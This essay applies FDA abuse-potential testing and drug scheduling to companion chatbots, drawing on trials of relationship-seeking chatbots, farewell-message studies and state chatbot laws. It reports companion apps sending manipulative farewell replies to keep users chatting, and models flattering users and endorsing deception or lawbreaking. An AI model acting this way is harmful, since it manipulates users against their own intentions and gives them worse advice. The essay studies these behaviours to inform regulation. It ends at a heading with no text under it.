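The FDA defines drug abuse as the intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, even once, to get a desired psychological or physiological effect. In physical dependence, the body has adapted to repeated use, so stopping abruptly causes withdrawal symptoms. In psychological dependence, a person has impaired control over their use because the drug is rewarding or because they feel distressed without it. Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect after repeated use.

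A drug can cause dependence without having abuse potential. Patients who suddenly stop taking antidepressants can have withdrawal symptoms, for example, but people don't abuse antidepressants. The FDA therefore doesn't treat physical dependence or tolerance as proof of abuse potential, although either can make a drug that is already rewarding more dangerous. The same caution applies to chatbots, because someone who is upset at losing one may have lost control over their use or may simply miss something that was helping them.

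The definition of abuse is harder to apply to chatbots, because it depends on a contrast with therapeutic use. Hardly anyone uses a companion chatbot on a doctor's advice, so almost every pleasant chat would count as abuse, as would almost every glass of wine. A test for chatbots therefore has to measure something worse than enjoyment. Psychological dependence is the best candidate, because people who can't stop when they want to are worse off by their own standards.

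### The FDA's four questions and the human study

The FDA's assessment follows four questions:

1. Does the drug, or any major substance the body turns it into, act on the brain and spinal cord?
2. If it does, do animals respond to it as they do to known drugs of abuse? In one experiment, animals can press a lever to give themselves a dose. In another, they learn to press one lever after receiving a known drug and a different lever after an inactive substance, and researchers then see which lever they press after the new drug.
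3. Do the animal results, or reports of effects such as euphoria in early clinical trials, justify a study in people who use drugs recreationally?
4. Does all the evidence together show that the drug has abuse potential, so that the government should control it?

The study in the third question is called a human abuse potential study. Its participants are experienced recreational users of similar drugs, because they can recognise the effects and tolerate them. They are usually between 18 and 55. A company testing a new sedative, for example, would recruit people who have recently taken sedatives for fun. The FDA advises companies to exclude anyone who is dependent on a drug other than caffeine or nicotine, is in treatment or recovery, or has a serious psychiatric condition.

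Volunteers first go through a qualification phase. Each takes a placebo and a known drug of abuse, usually without knowing which is which, and rates how much they like each on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. To continue, a volunteer must rate the placebo between 40 and 60, and the known drug outside that range and at least 15 points from the placebo. This removes people who can't tell the two apart.

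In the main phase, each participant takes every treatment in random order, with breaks long enough for the previous drug to leave the body. The treatments are a placebo, one or two doses of the known drug, and at least three doses of the new drug, up to two or three times the highest dose a doctor would prescribe, if that is safe. About every 30 minutes for the first several hours after taking a pill, participants rate how much they like it. The main result is each person's highest rating, called the peak effect. Researchers also ask later, including the next day, whether the person would take the drug again.

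The company then compares the average peak ratings for the known drug (C), the placebo (P) and the test drug (T). It sets three margins in advance, δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃, and tries to show that:

- C − P > δ₁, so the study can detect a drug that people like
- C − T > δ₂, so people like the new drug less than the known one
- T − P < δ₃, so people like the new drug little or no more than a placebo

Analysts start by assuming that the new drug is as open to abuse as the known one, and the company needs data strong enough to reject that assumption. A small or sloppy study therefore counts against the company. This may be the most useful part of the method for chatbots, since a company that wanted a favorable result would have to pay for a good trial.

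### OxyContin's label

An assessment can go badly wrong if it tests the wrong thing, or nothing. Purdue Pharma's OxyContin is a tablet that releases the opioid painkiller oxycodone over about 12 hours. When the FDA approved it in December 1995, the label stated that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of a drug. The belief had some basis, since earlier experiments had found that people who abuse drugs prefer fast-acting ones. Purdue's slow-release morphine tablet, MS Contin, had also been on sale for years without significant reports of abuse.

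But Purdue had no clinical study showing that the claim was true of OxyContin. In Marketplace's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Response* (2017), the company says the FDA added the sentence on its own initiative and didn't require studies to support it. Purdue has an obvious interest in attributing the sentence to the FDA, but the FDA has acknowledged that it believed the claim at the time.

The claim depended on people swallowing the tablet whole. Crushing it releases the oxycodone all at once. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective in Light of the Opioid Epidemic* reports that when OxyContin went on sale in 1996, it was already known that 68% of the oxycodone could be extracted from a crushed tablet. The original label warned patients that a crushed tablet could release a toxic dose. Jenkins (2002), who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate that the agency had not expected crushing,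 followed by snorting or injecting, to become widespread.

The FDA removed the sentence in July 2001, after OxyContin had been on sale for five years, and added a boxed warning that the drug's abuse liability was similar to morphine's. GAO's *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion*, a 2003 audit for Congress, found that Purdue had relied on the FDA-approved label to market the drug as having low abuse liability. Purdue later changed the tablet to make it harder to snort or inject. In a test of the new version, recreational opioid users snorted it crushed and compared it with the crushed original, according to an FDA document. A similar test of the original tablet before 1996 would probably have exposed the problem.

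Asking a chatbot to behave differently is the equivalent of crushing the tablet. A company might submit a polite, reserved assistant for testing, and a user might then tell it to talk like a close friend. A test that doesn't allow for this would repeat the mistake made with the tablet.

### A four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

The nearest thing to a human abuse potential study of a chatbot is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted to vary how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, as a pharmacologist varies a dose.

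They used a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The researchers assembled about 16,000 training examples that paired a warm, personal reply with a cold, formal one. From these they learned a single list of numbers, v, to add to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The altered model replaces the original activations, h, with h + λv. A positive λ makes warm replies more likely, a negative λ makes cold replies more likely, and λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The team made five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of how relationship-seeking the chatbot was rose steadily with λ, while its replies stayed about as coherent.

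Users can't undo steering as easily as they can a written instruction such as "be warm". When simulated users asked for a change of manner partway through a conversation, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Models that had only been given instructions shifted by about 4 points, and the unsteered Llama was similarly easy to change. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the result suggests that users can very easily change an ordinary chatbot's manner, much as drug users crush pills made to be swallowed whole.

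The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, the same people as in the AI Security Institute's survey of emotional AI use. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

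The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions (positive λ) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (negative λ) in the four-week trial. All scales except health run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions, on average | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No detectable difference | Stable |
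| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher | Rose in all groups, slightly faster for relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10 points higher | Fell in all groups, faster for relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher | Compared at the start and end only |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable difference | Compared at the start and end only |

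Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but people with addictions can want a drug more and more while enjoying it less. In the trial, relationship-seeking chatbots lost 62% of their advantage in how engaging people found them, while separation distress, the researchers' term for sadness at the end of each week's conversations, increased.

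The pattern is real but weaker than the 62% fall suggests. Slightly more than half of that fall came from people coming to like the cold chatbots more. Ratings of the relationship-seeking ones fell by only about three points out of 100 over the month. Separation distress also rose for everyone, but mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it is hard to tell growing attachment from an ordinary reaction to something ending.

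#### Moderate intensity had the largest effect

For most drugs of abuse, a larger dose produces more dependence. In this trial, however, engagement, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, then fell at λ = 1. The most effusive version seems to have put people off, perhaps because they found its displays of emotion and claims to have lived a human life hard to accept from a machine.

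The FDA asks for tests at doses above the therapeutic range because abuse is most likely to show there. But testing a chatbot only at its most effusive could make it look safer than it is, so a regulator would need to test intermediate levels too. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that models had become more relationship-seeking over time. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a λ of about 0.28. If the trend has continued, newer chatbots may be closer to the peak.

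#### Wanting more while liking less

The researchers also sorted individual participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of participants, the largest group. But 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency formation.

This doesn't mean that 23% of users became dependent. The sorting counted only the direction of each change, so it would include someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. The figure also includes people who used relationship-avoiding chatbots. It is more informative to compare the groups. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person showed the pattern. The ratio was about one in 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with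 a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. If a similar ratio held for real dependence, it would affect a very large number of people, given how many use chatbots.

#### Wellbeing, and the limits of the trial

Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on people's mental health. People felt slightly better just after each conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This could mean the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did some good.

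To decide between these, the researchers compared both groups with the people who had had only one session. The political group had improved relative to them and the emotional group had not, which suggests a missed benefit more than an injury. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for one. The same weakness affects the finding that people were twice as likely to choose to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month as after a single session. It doesn't affect the comparisons between versions of the chatbot, because the researchers assigned people to those at random.

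Other limits of the trial matter more to a regulator. Participants were paid to talk to the chatbot for a fixed few minutes a day, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would lose control of their use, a central feature of psychological dependence. Most of the evidence of attachment comes from people's own ratings. The main behavioural measure was whether people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye at the end. Overall, 44% did, with no significant difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the effects may be due to flattery rather than warmth. The participants were a cross-section of British adults, but the worst reported harms have involved teenagers and people who were already unwell.

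### Farewells and flattery

Two other lines of research help show what a chatbot trial should measure. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected the 1,200 farewell messages mentioned earlier by having GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion app, then said it was leaving. Among five popular apps, the share of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, designed for wellbeing, produced none in 200 attempts. The behaviour is therefore a product choice, and a regulator can check for it cheaply without human users.

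The team then tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After a reply hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Replies that used guilt or pressure also kept people chatting, but had a smaller effect.

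Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of people had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed out of politeness. A minute and a half of extra chat is far from dependence, but the experiment shows that time spent on an app is a poor measure of how much people like it. It also suggests that trials would do better to measure how long people stay after they have decided to leave.

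How much users like a chatbot can also be misleading. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

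An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which 800 people talked to either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends than the other group. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

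Despite the paper's title, wanting to use a chatbot again after one conversation isn't dependence in the FDA's sense, and people also go back to products that serve them well. The more important result for a regulator is that participants preferred the chatbot that gave them worse advice. A company's chatbot could therefore score well on user satisfaction because of the behaviour that a safety test should catch.

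### A protocol for chatbots

A workable test could follow the FDA's sequence of cheap screening and then a human trial. The screening would use simulated users instead of animals. They would say they were leaving, express mistaken beliefs and ask the chatbot to act as a lover or best friend, and the regulator would score the replies for abuse liability. The requests to play a role are important because they test the chatbot after a user has changed its manner, which is the equivalent of testing a crushed pill. Chatbots that scored low throughout could skip the human trial.

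**Comparators.** The trial would need a version of the same chatbot with the relationship-seeking behaviour turned down, and a reference chatbot known to create attachment. The regulator could keep a fixed open-weight model as the reference, steered to the level at which Kirk and colleagues found the strongest effects, so that every company faces the same benchmark. Another group would spend the same time on something else, such as keeping a diary, to show whether talking to any chatbot affects wellbeing.

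Some participants should come from the general adult population, and others should already use chatbots for company, since they are the closest equivalent of recreational drug users. Each participant should use only one version of the chatbot. Drug studies can give everyone every treatment because a drug leaves the body at a known rate, but there is no known waiting period after which an attachment to a chatbot is gone.

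An eight-week trial would be a reasonable compromise. Twelve weeks or more would be better for detecting dependence, but the company might have replaced the chatbot by the time the results came out. For the first four weeks, participants would use the chatbot for a set time each day. For the next three, they could use it as much as they liked, after first writing down how much they intended to use it. In the last week, they would have no access.

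The main endpoints should be how far people exceeded the limit they set themselves, how long they stayed after saying goodbye, and how much distress they felt in the week without access. Ratings of how much people like the chatbot would be secondary, and useful mainly for spotting those who want it more while enjoying it less. Researchers should also track sleep, time spent with other people and mental health, because heavy use matters most if it displaces something better.

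The three comparisons from the drug study would work with little change. The reference chatbot has to produce clearly more dependence than the plain one, or the trial is invalid. The new chatbot has to produce clearly less than the reference, and no more than a small margin above the plain version. The size of that margin is a political choice, and a smaller margin requires a larger trial. Suppose that 21% of people show the pattern of wanting more and liking less with the plain version, and that the regulator wants to rule out one extra case for every 23 users. A new chatbot that causes no extra cases would then need roughly 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing. Ruling out one extra case for every 11 users would require about 250 per group.

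That is expensive for a start-up but not for a large developer. Kirk and colleagues ran all three of their studies between April and June 2025. A regulator would next have to decide what a bad score should lead to. Whatever it decides, companies shouldn't be allowed to advertise a good score as proof that their chatbot isn't addictive, as Purdue did with its label.

### Placebos, blinding and vulnerable users

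The most basic objection to such a trial is that no chatbot can serve as a true placebo. A sugar pill has no pharmacological effect, but even a cold chatbot holds a conversation, and people in the four-week trial grew to like the cold ones. The choice of comparator also changes the result. Kirk and colleagues compared relationship-seeking versions with versions that were colder than the original model, so their figure of one extra case in 23 is probably higher than it would be against an ordinary assistant. This is a good reason to use several comparators, and to use the scores to rank products rather than to measure danger in absolute terms.

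Blinding is also imperfect, since researchers cannot hide from participants that a chatbot is affectionate. Drug studies have much the same weakness, because experienced users can usually tell a sedative from a placebo, and the qualification phase selects people who can. Researchers can still conceal which version they suspect of causing harm. They can also give each participant only one version, so that participants have nothing to compare it with. Measuring behaviour helps too, because people can adjust a rating to please the researchers more easily than they can adjust eight weeks of use.

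The ethical objection is harder to answer, because the people most likely to be harmed are those with psychosis, severe depression or few human contacts. It would be wrong to give them, or children, a chatbot to see whether they become dependent on it. The FDA's human studies also leave out dependent and seriously ill people, so a drug can pass and still be dangerous to them. A regulator could include people with mild symptoms, under a clinician's supervision, once the trial in healthy adults had gone well. For everyone else, it would have to rely on simulated users before release and reports of harm afterwards. Passing the trial would therefore be little evidence that a chatbot is safe for children.

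A final objection is that people may become attached to a chatbot because it is useful. The FDA handles a similar problem with medicines by considering what the drug is for. It generally doesn't count elevated mood from an antidepressant, or sleepiness from a sleeping pill, as a sign of abuse potential unless the drug also has a clear euphoric effect. In the four-week trial, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging but no more helpful, so usefulness doesn't seem to explain the extra attachment.

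But the experiments on sycophancy show that people aren't reliable judges of whether a chatbot has helped them. A trial should therefore measure usefulness by results, such as whether a participant settled a quarrel or slept better. If users are reluctant to give up a chatbot and it measurably improves their lives, a regulator should treat it more like an antidepressant than like OxyContin.

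## Sorting chatbots into risk classes

Once regulators have measured how strong a hold a chatbot has on its users, they must decide how strictly to regulate it. Drug regulators make this kind of decision by sorting drugs into classes, called schedules, with different rules for each. Governments could sort chatbots in a similar way, with few rules for a plain assistant and many for a chatbot that acts like a lover. But the criteria are hard to choose, and those in American drug law fit chatbots badly.

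### The Controlled Substances Act

To place a drug in one of the Controlled Substances Act's five schedules, officials must determine its potential for abuse, whether it has an accepted medical use in the US, and how safe it is or how much dependence it causes. The table summarises the findings required for each schedule in the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), with well-known drugs as examples.

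| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps with severe restrictions | May cause severe dependence | Fentanyl, methadone |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | May cause moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids |
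| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Diazepam, zolpidem |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Cough syrups with a little codeine |

Officials weigh eight factors in making these findings. Four concern abuse: the drug's potential for abuse, the history and current pattern of that abuse, its scope and significance, and the risk of dependence. The others are the drug's pharmacological effects, the state of scientific knowledge, the risk to public health, and whether the substance is an immediate precursor of an already controlled drug. Most of these factors could apply to a chatbot with little rewording.

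The Act gives the final decision to the attorney general, who has delegated it to the DEA since 1973. But the DEA must accept the scientific and medical conclusions of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and it can't control a drug that HHS recommends leaving uncontrolled. A chatbot law could copy this arrangement, which would let health officials block restrictions that a law enforcement agency wants to impose in response to a scare.

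The process can take years, as it has for marijuana, and a chatbot company might release a dozen models in that time. In 2023 HHS recommended moving marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III. That required an accepted medical use, which no rigorous trials had established. HHS adopted a new test that widespread clinical experience could satisfy, and cited more than 30,000 practitioners who had recommended marijuana to patients (Mikos, 2024). In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved FDA-approved and state-licensed medical marijuana products to Schedule III, using a power to carry out drug treaties that lets it skip the usual findings. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that marijuana in general was still awaiting a judge's decision in early November.

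Alcohol and tobacco would be candidates for Schedule I if Congress hadn't exempted them, since people abuse both and neither has an accepted medical use. According to case notes archived by the drug-information site Erowid, a federal court upheld the exemption in 1980, reasoning that Congress thought other kinds of regulation suited the two drugs better.

### Do the classes track harm?

The main criticism of drug schedules is that they don't reflect how harmful the drugs are. When 17 American experts rated the harms of different drugs, heroin was the only Schedule I drug among the five they rated most harmful, while four of the five they rated least harmful were in Schedule I, according to Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026).

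The best-known ranking of drugs comes from the UK, which puts illegal drugs in Classes A, B and C to determine the criminal penalties. In 2009 the home secretary dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's drug advisory council after he argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than LSD. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reported the results of a one-day workshop in which a panel of specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine of these covered harm to users, such as death, dependence and lost relationships, and the other seven covered harm to others, such as crime, family breakdown and economic cost.

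On each criterion the most harmful drug scored 100, and a drug half as harmful scored 50. The panel then weighted the criteria by asking how large the difference between 0 and 100 was on each, and how much they cared about it. A drug's overall harm, H, is the weighted sum of its scores:

H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₆s₁₆

Here s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, with 46% of the total going to harms to users and 54% to harms to others.

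Alcohol came first with 72, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20, ecstasy 9 and LSD 7. The correlation between these scores and the UK's legal classes was 0.04, or practically none. Ecstasy and LSD are in Class A with heroin, while alcohol is in no class. The weights depend on judgement, but moderate changes to them didn't alter the top of the ranking. Crack would have overtaken alcohol only if harm to users had counted for nearly 70% of the total.

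Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, argue that such a ranking can't settle how to classify a drug. They point out that the panel scored harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for society as a whole, so the sum measures neither harm per user nor total harm. Tobacco scored only about a third higher than GHB, a sedative taken at parties, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users. The ranking also leaves out the pleasure people get from drugs. And some harms, such as gang violence, come from prohibition as much as from the drug. A government choosing a drug's class needs to know how much reclassifying it would change the harm, and a score based on harm under current law doesn't measure that.

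Nutt replied that the ranking was imperfect but good enough to be useful, and that every decision about a drug's class already reduces its harms to a single scale (Medical Xpress, 2011). By the critics' own account, the panel scored harm to users per person, so the small number of LSD users can't explain LSD's low score on that measure. This weakens one of their reasons for saying that a mismatch between harm and legal class isn't in itself evidence of bad policy, which is that a ban may be what keeps use low.

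They also object that adding up scores treats dependence as one harm among many, when its importance depends on the others. This objection matters more for chatbots. People can't give up water, but it does them no damage, and arsenic is poisonous, but nobody wants it, so neither is much of a social problem. The danger comes from products that damage people and keep them coming back. Regulators should therefore classify chatbots by dependence and damage together, so that a high score for attachment alone wouldn't put a harmless companion in the strictest class.

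Caulkins and colleagues would replace the ranking with a matrix. It would have a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under current law and one under the proposed change. For a companion chatbot, the second row would have to include what its users would do without it, such as seeing more of their friends or running an unfiltered model on a laptop.

### Three imagined chatbots

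Some romantic companion chatbots might remember birthdays, tell users they love them and plead with them to stay. If a legislature applied the drug schedule test to such a companion, and a trial found a high potential for abuse, it would belong in Schedule I with heroin, because it has no accepted medical use and no doctor has established how to supervise its use safely. Companies could supply it only for licensed research, and anyone who kept it on their phone would be committing a crime. A much milder companion would also go in Schedule I, because every other schedule requires a medical use.

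A general assistant with memory would also be hard to schedule. It might write code and plan meals but also remember the user's divorce, and a trial might find that a few people become dependent on it. It has no accepted medical use, so it couldn't go in Schedules II to V. Schedule I is meant for drugs with a high potential for abuse, but the DEA has long maintained that a drug with some potential for abuse belongs there too if it has no accepted medical use. The government would have to put the assistant in the same schedule as heroin or leave it unscheduled.

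The medical-use finding can also lead to the opposite absurdity. If 30,000 therapists advised their clients to talk to the assistant between appointments, then under the reasoning HHS used for marijuana, it would have an accepted medical use. It could then move to a lower schedule, where people would need a prescription to use it even for non-medical tasks, such as working on a spreadsheet.

The test works properly only for a therapy bot that has reduced depression in randomised trials and has FDA authorisation. Regulators can weigh its benefit to patients against its modest potential for abuse and put it in Schedule IV or V. But medical device law already covers such a bot.

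American drug law has the same gap. In *The right schedule for marijuana (among other drugs) does not yet exist*, Lawrence and Pozen (2026) observe that no schedule permits the sale of a drug for pleasure within reasonable limits. They propose one for relatively benign drugs, with controls on potency, additives, marketing and corporate lobbying, and they want officials to count recreational and other non-medical benefits. A similar class would suit companion and assistant chatbots far better than any of the five existing schedules.

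### Defining the class by product

American states have left medical use out of their chatbot laws. Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, when *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

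Most of these laws cover chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots with business uses or other narrow functions, such as a limited feature of a video game.

Small differences in wording can determine whether a law covers the most popular products. New York's companion law exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" research, technical help or greater efficiency, while California exempts only those "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT but New York's may not. New York's wording has the same weakness as the FDA's intended-use rule, because a company can influence its legal position through its advertising.

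The twelve laws distinguish between users more than between chatbots. All require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. All but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties when the user is a minor. Each state therefore treats a reserved companion and a clingy one broadly alike. Connecticut comes closest to grading products by risk, because it bars companies from offering minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions.

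### Defining the class by feature

New York has since passed a second law, S9051B, which regulates particular behaviours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. It covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a company may not let a chatbot do any of the following with a user under 18:

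1. suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
2. imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. present its output as personal opinion or make emotional appeals
4. flatter the user
5. raise the user's emotions without being asked
6. use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session
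7. deceive minors about being a machine
8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general specifies by regulation
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
11. put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
12. produce sexually explicit material

Adults can use these features only after the company has checked their age. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The attorney general's power to add restricted features is the part of the law most like drug scheduling. Unlike the DEA, however, the attorney general needs no evaluation from health officials and has no list of factors to weigh.

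This approach deals sensibly with the romantic companion and the general assistant. A 15-year-old would lose nearly everything that defines the companion, but could still use the assistant for algebra. It deals badly with the therapy bot, because a chatbot that treats depression has to ask how the patient feels and remember last week's answer, and New York's law has no exemption for clinically tested products. Legislators could fix this by exempting products that the FDA has authorised for minors. The drug schedules have the opposite problem, since the therapy bot is the only one of the three that they classify sensibly.

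The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft of the law was too broad, covering tutoring tools, shopping assistants and coding assistants. The final text exempts customer service, technical help and research tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. A broad definition does less damage in a law that restricts features than in one that restricts whole products, since a coding assistant loses little if it can't claim to have feelings. The rule on memory does more damage, because a tutoring chatbot would have to forget that a pupil has dyslexia.

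A more serious problem is that the law sets no threshold. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that it's unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The law doesn't define flattery, and it applies to output "at any point" in a conversation, so one overgenerous compliment might be a violation. Drug law, by contrast, takes quantity into account. Codeine alone is in Schedule II, a tablet that combines up to 90 milligrams of it with another medicine can be in Schedule III, and a weak cough syrup can be in Schedule V.

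A chatbot law could grade sycophancy in a similar way, by how much more often a model endorses users' actions than people do, which Cheng and colleagues measured. Warmth would be harder to grade, because in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, moderate warmth produced more attachment than maximum warmth.

### Licensing low-risk products in New Zealand

Lists of products or features leave companies free to sell anything that isn't on them. New Zealand's government had this problem with synthetic cannabis, as sellers kept replacing the ingredients it banned. Parliament therefore passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013, by 119 votes to one, which banned the sale of all new recreational drugs unless the maker could show that a product posed "no more than a low risk of harm". Adults could buy approved products for pleasure from licensed shops, an option missing from the American schedules.

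Full testing would take years, so the regulator gave interim approval to some products already on the market. The number of products on sale fell from hundreds to fewer than 50, and the number of shops selling them fell from thousands to about 150. But the makers hadn't put the approved products through clinical trials. Doctors and families reported dependence, withdrawal and psychosis, and crowds outside the remaining shops made the trade more visible. In May 2014, four months before an election, Parliament cancelled every interim approval.

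The same amendment barred the regulator's expert committee from considering animal tests in support of a product, although foreign animal data could still count against one. This left makers with no practical way to show that a new drug was safe enough to try on people. The regulator approved no products in the decade that followed, so the licensing law became a ban in practice. Illegal synthetic cannabis stayed on the market, and officials linked it to about 40 deaths in the year to mid-2018. Much stronger compounds had arrived by then, so the end of legal sales may not have caused those deaths.

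A chatbot licence could easily go wrong in the same ways. No legislature would switch off ChatGPT while its maker gathered evidence, so existing products would need interim approval, and the public would blame the regulator for any harm those products did. Making interim approval conditional on releasing usage data would help, as would withdrawing approval one product at a time.

Evidence should be easier to obtain for chatbots than for drugs, because simulated users can replace test animals. But a law that required proof that a companion chatbot is safe for children could amount to a ban, as New Zealand's rule on animal data did. No company could supply the proof, because the necessary trial on children would be unethical. Legislators who want to keep companions away from children would do better to ban them openly.

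### Products redesigned to escape the definition

Drug makers have long altered molecules to get around the law. In 1986 Congress responded with an analogue law. It treats an unlisted drug as Schedule I if its structure is substantially similar to that of a Schedule I or II drug and it has, or its seller claims it has, a similar or stronger effect. The law applies only to substances intended for human consumption, so sellers labelled their products as bath salts or plant food.

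The similarity test has also caused trouble in court. In a case about the stimulant AET, a judge dismissed the charge because scientists didn't agree on whether AET's structure was substantially similar to that of two listed hallucinogens. The law was unconstitutionally vague as applied to AET, according to notes archived by Erowid. The DEA then added AET to Schedule I by name.

In 2012 Congress defined synthetic cannabis more precisely, as any chemical that activates a particular receptor in the brain and belongs to one of five structural families. Sellers moved to compounds outside the five, including XLR-11, which the DEA banned by temporary order in 2013. To issue such an order, the DEA only has to give 30 days' notice and consider three of the eight factors. The order lasts two years, with a possible third, and courts can't review it.

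Chatbot companies can redesign their products much faster than chemists can. If a law covers chatbots that sustain a relationship over several sessions, a company could offer one session that never ends. New York's 12-hour limit on personal information guards against this. But in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Such a hint needn't flatter the user, appeal to their emotions or claim a relationship, so it arguably falls outside all the features that New York lists.

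An analogue rule for chatbots could rely on effects alone. A regulator would treat an unlisted feature like a listed one if, in the same standard trial, it did at least as much to keep people using the chatbot against their own intentions. This avoids arguments about whether two designs are similar, and a company could run the trial itself before release, whereas a drug seller has to guess how a jury will judge a molecule. Penalties should be civil and start only after the regulator has given notice. Temporary orders would also suit software, but American courts are unlikely to accept an unreviewable order against a product that generates words.

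## Limits on dose

For most medicines, a patient's main protection against harm is the dose on the label. To set a dose limit, a regulator has to know how much of the drug a person receives, how people respond to different amounts, and which amounts do more good than harm. The FDA had this information when it reconsidered zolpidem in 2013. Trials showed that eight hours after taking a ten-milligram tablet, about 15% of women, but only 3% of men, still had enough of the drug in their blood to impair their driving. Women clear zolpidem more slowly, and five milligrams still helps many of them sleep, so the FDA halved their recommended starting dose.

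Pharmacologists summarise the safe range with a ratio called the therapeutic index:

TI = TD₅₀ / ED₅₀

ED₅₀ is the dose that helps half of the people who take a drug, and TD₅₀ is the dose that is toxic to half. A drug with a therapeutic index (TD₅₀ divided by ED₅₀) of 2 needs careful control, while an index of 100 leaves plenty of room for error. Nobody has measured either dose for a chatbot, and it isn't obvious what unit to use.

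### Minutes, sessions and intensity

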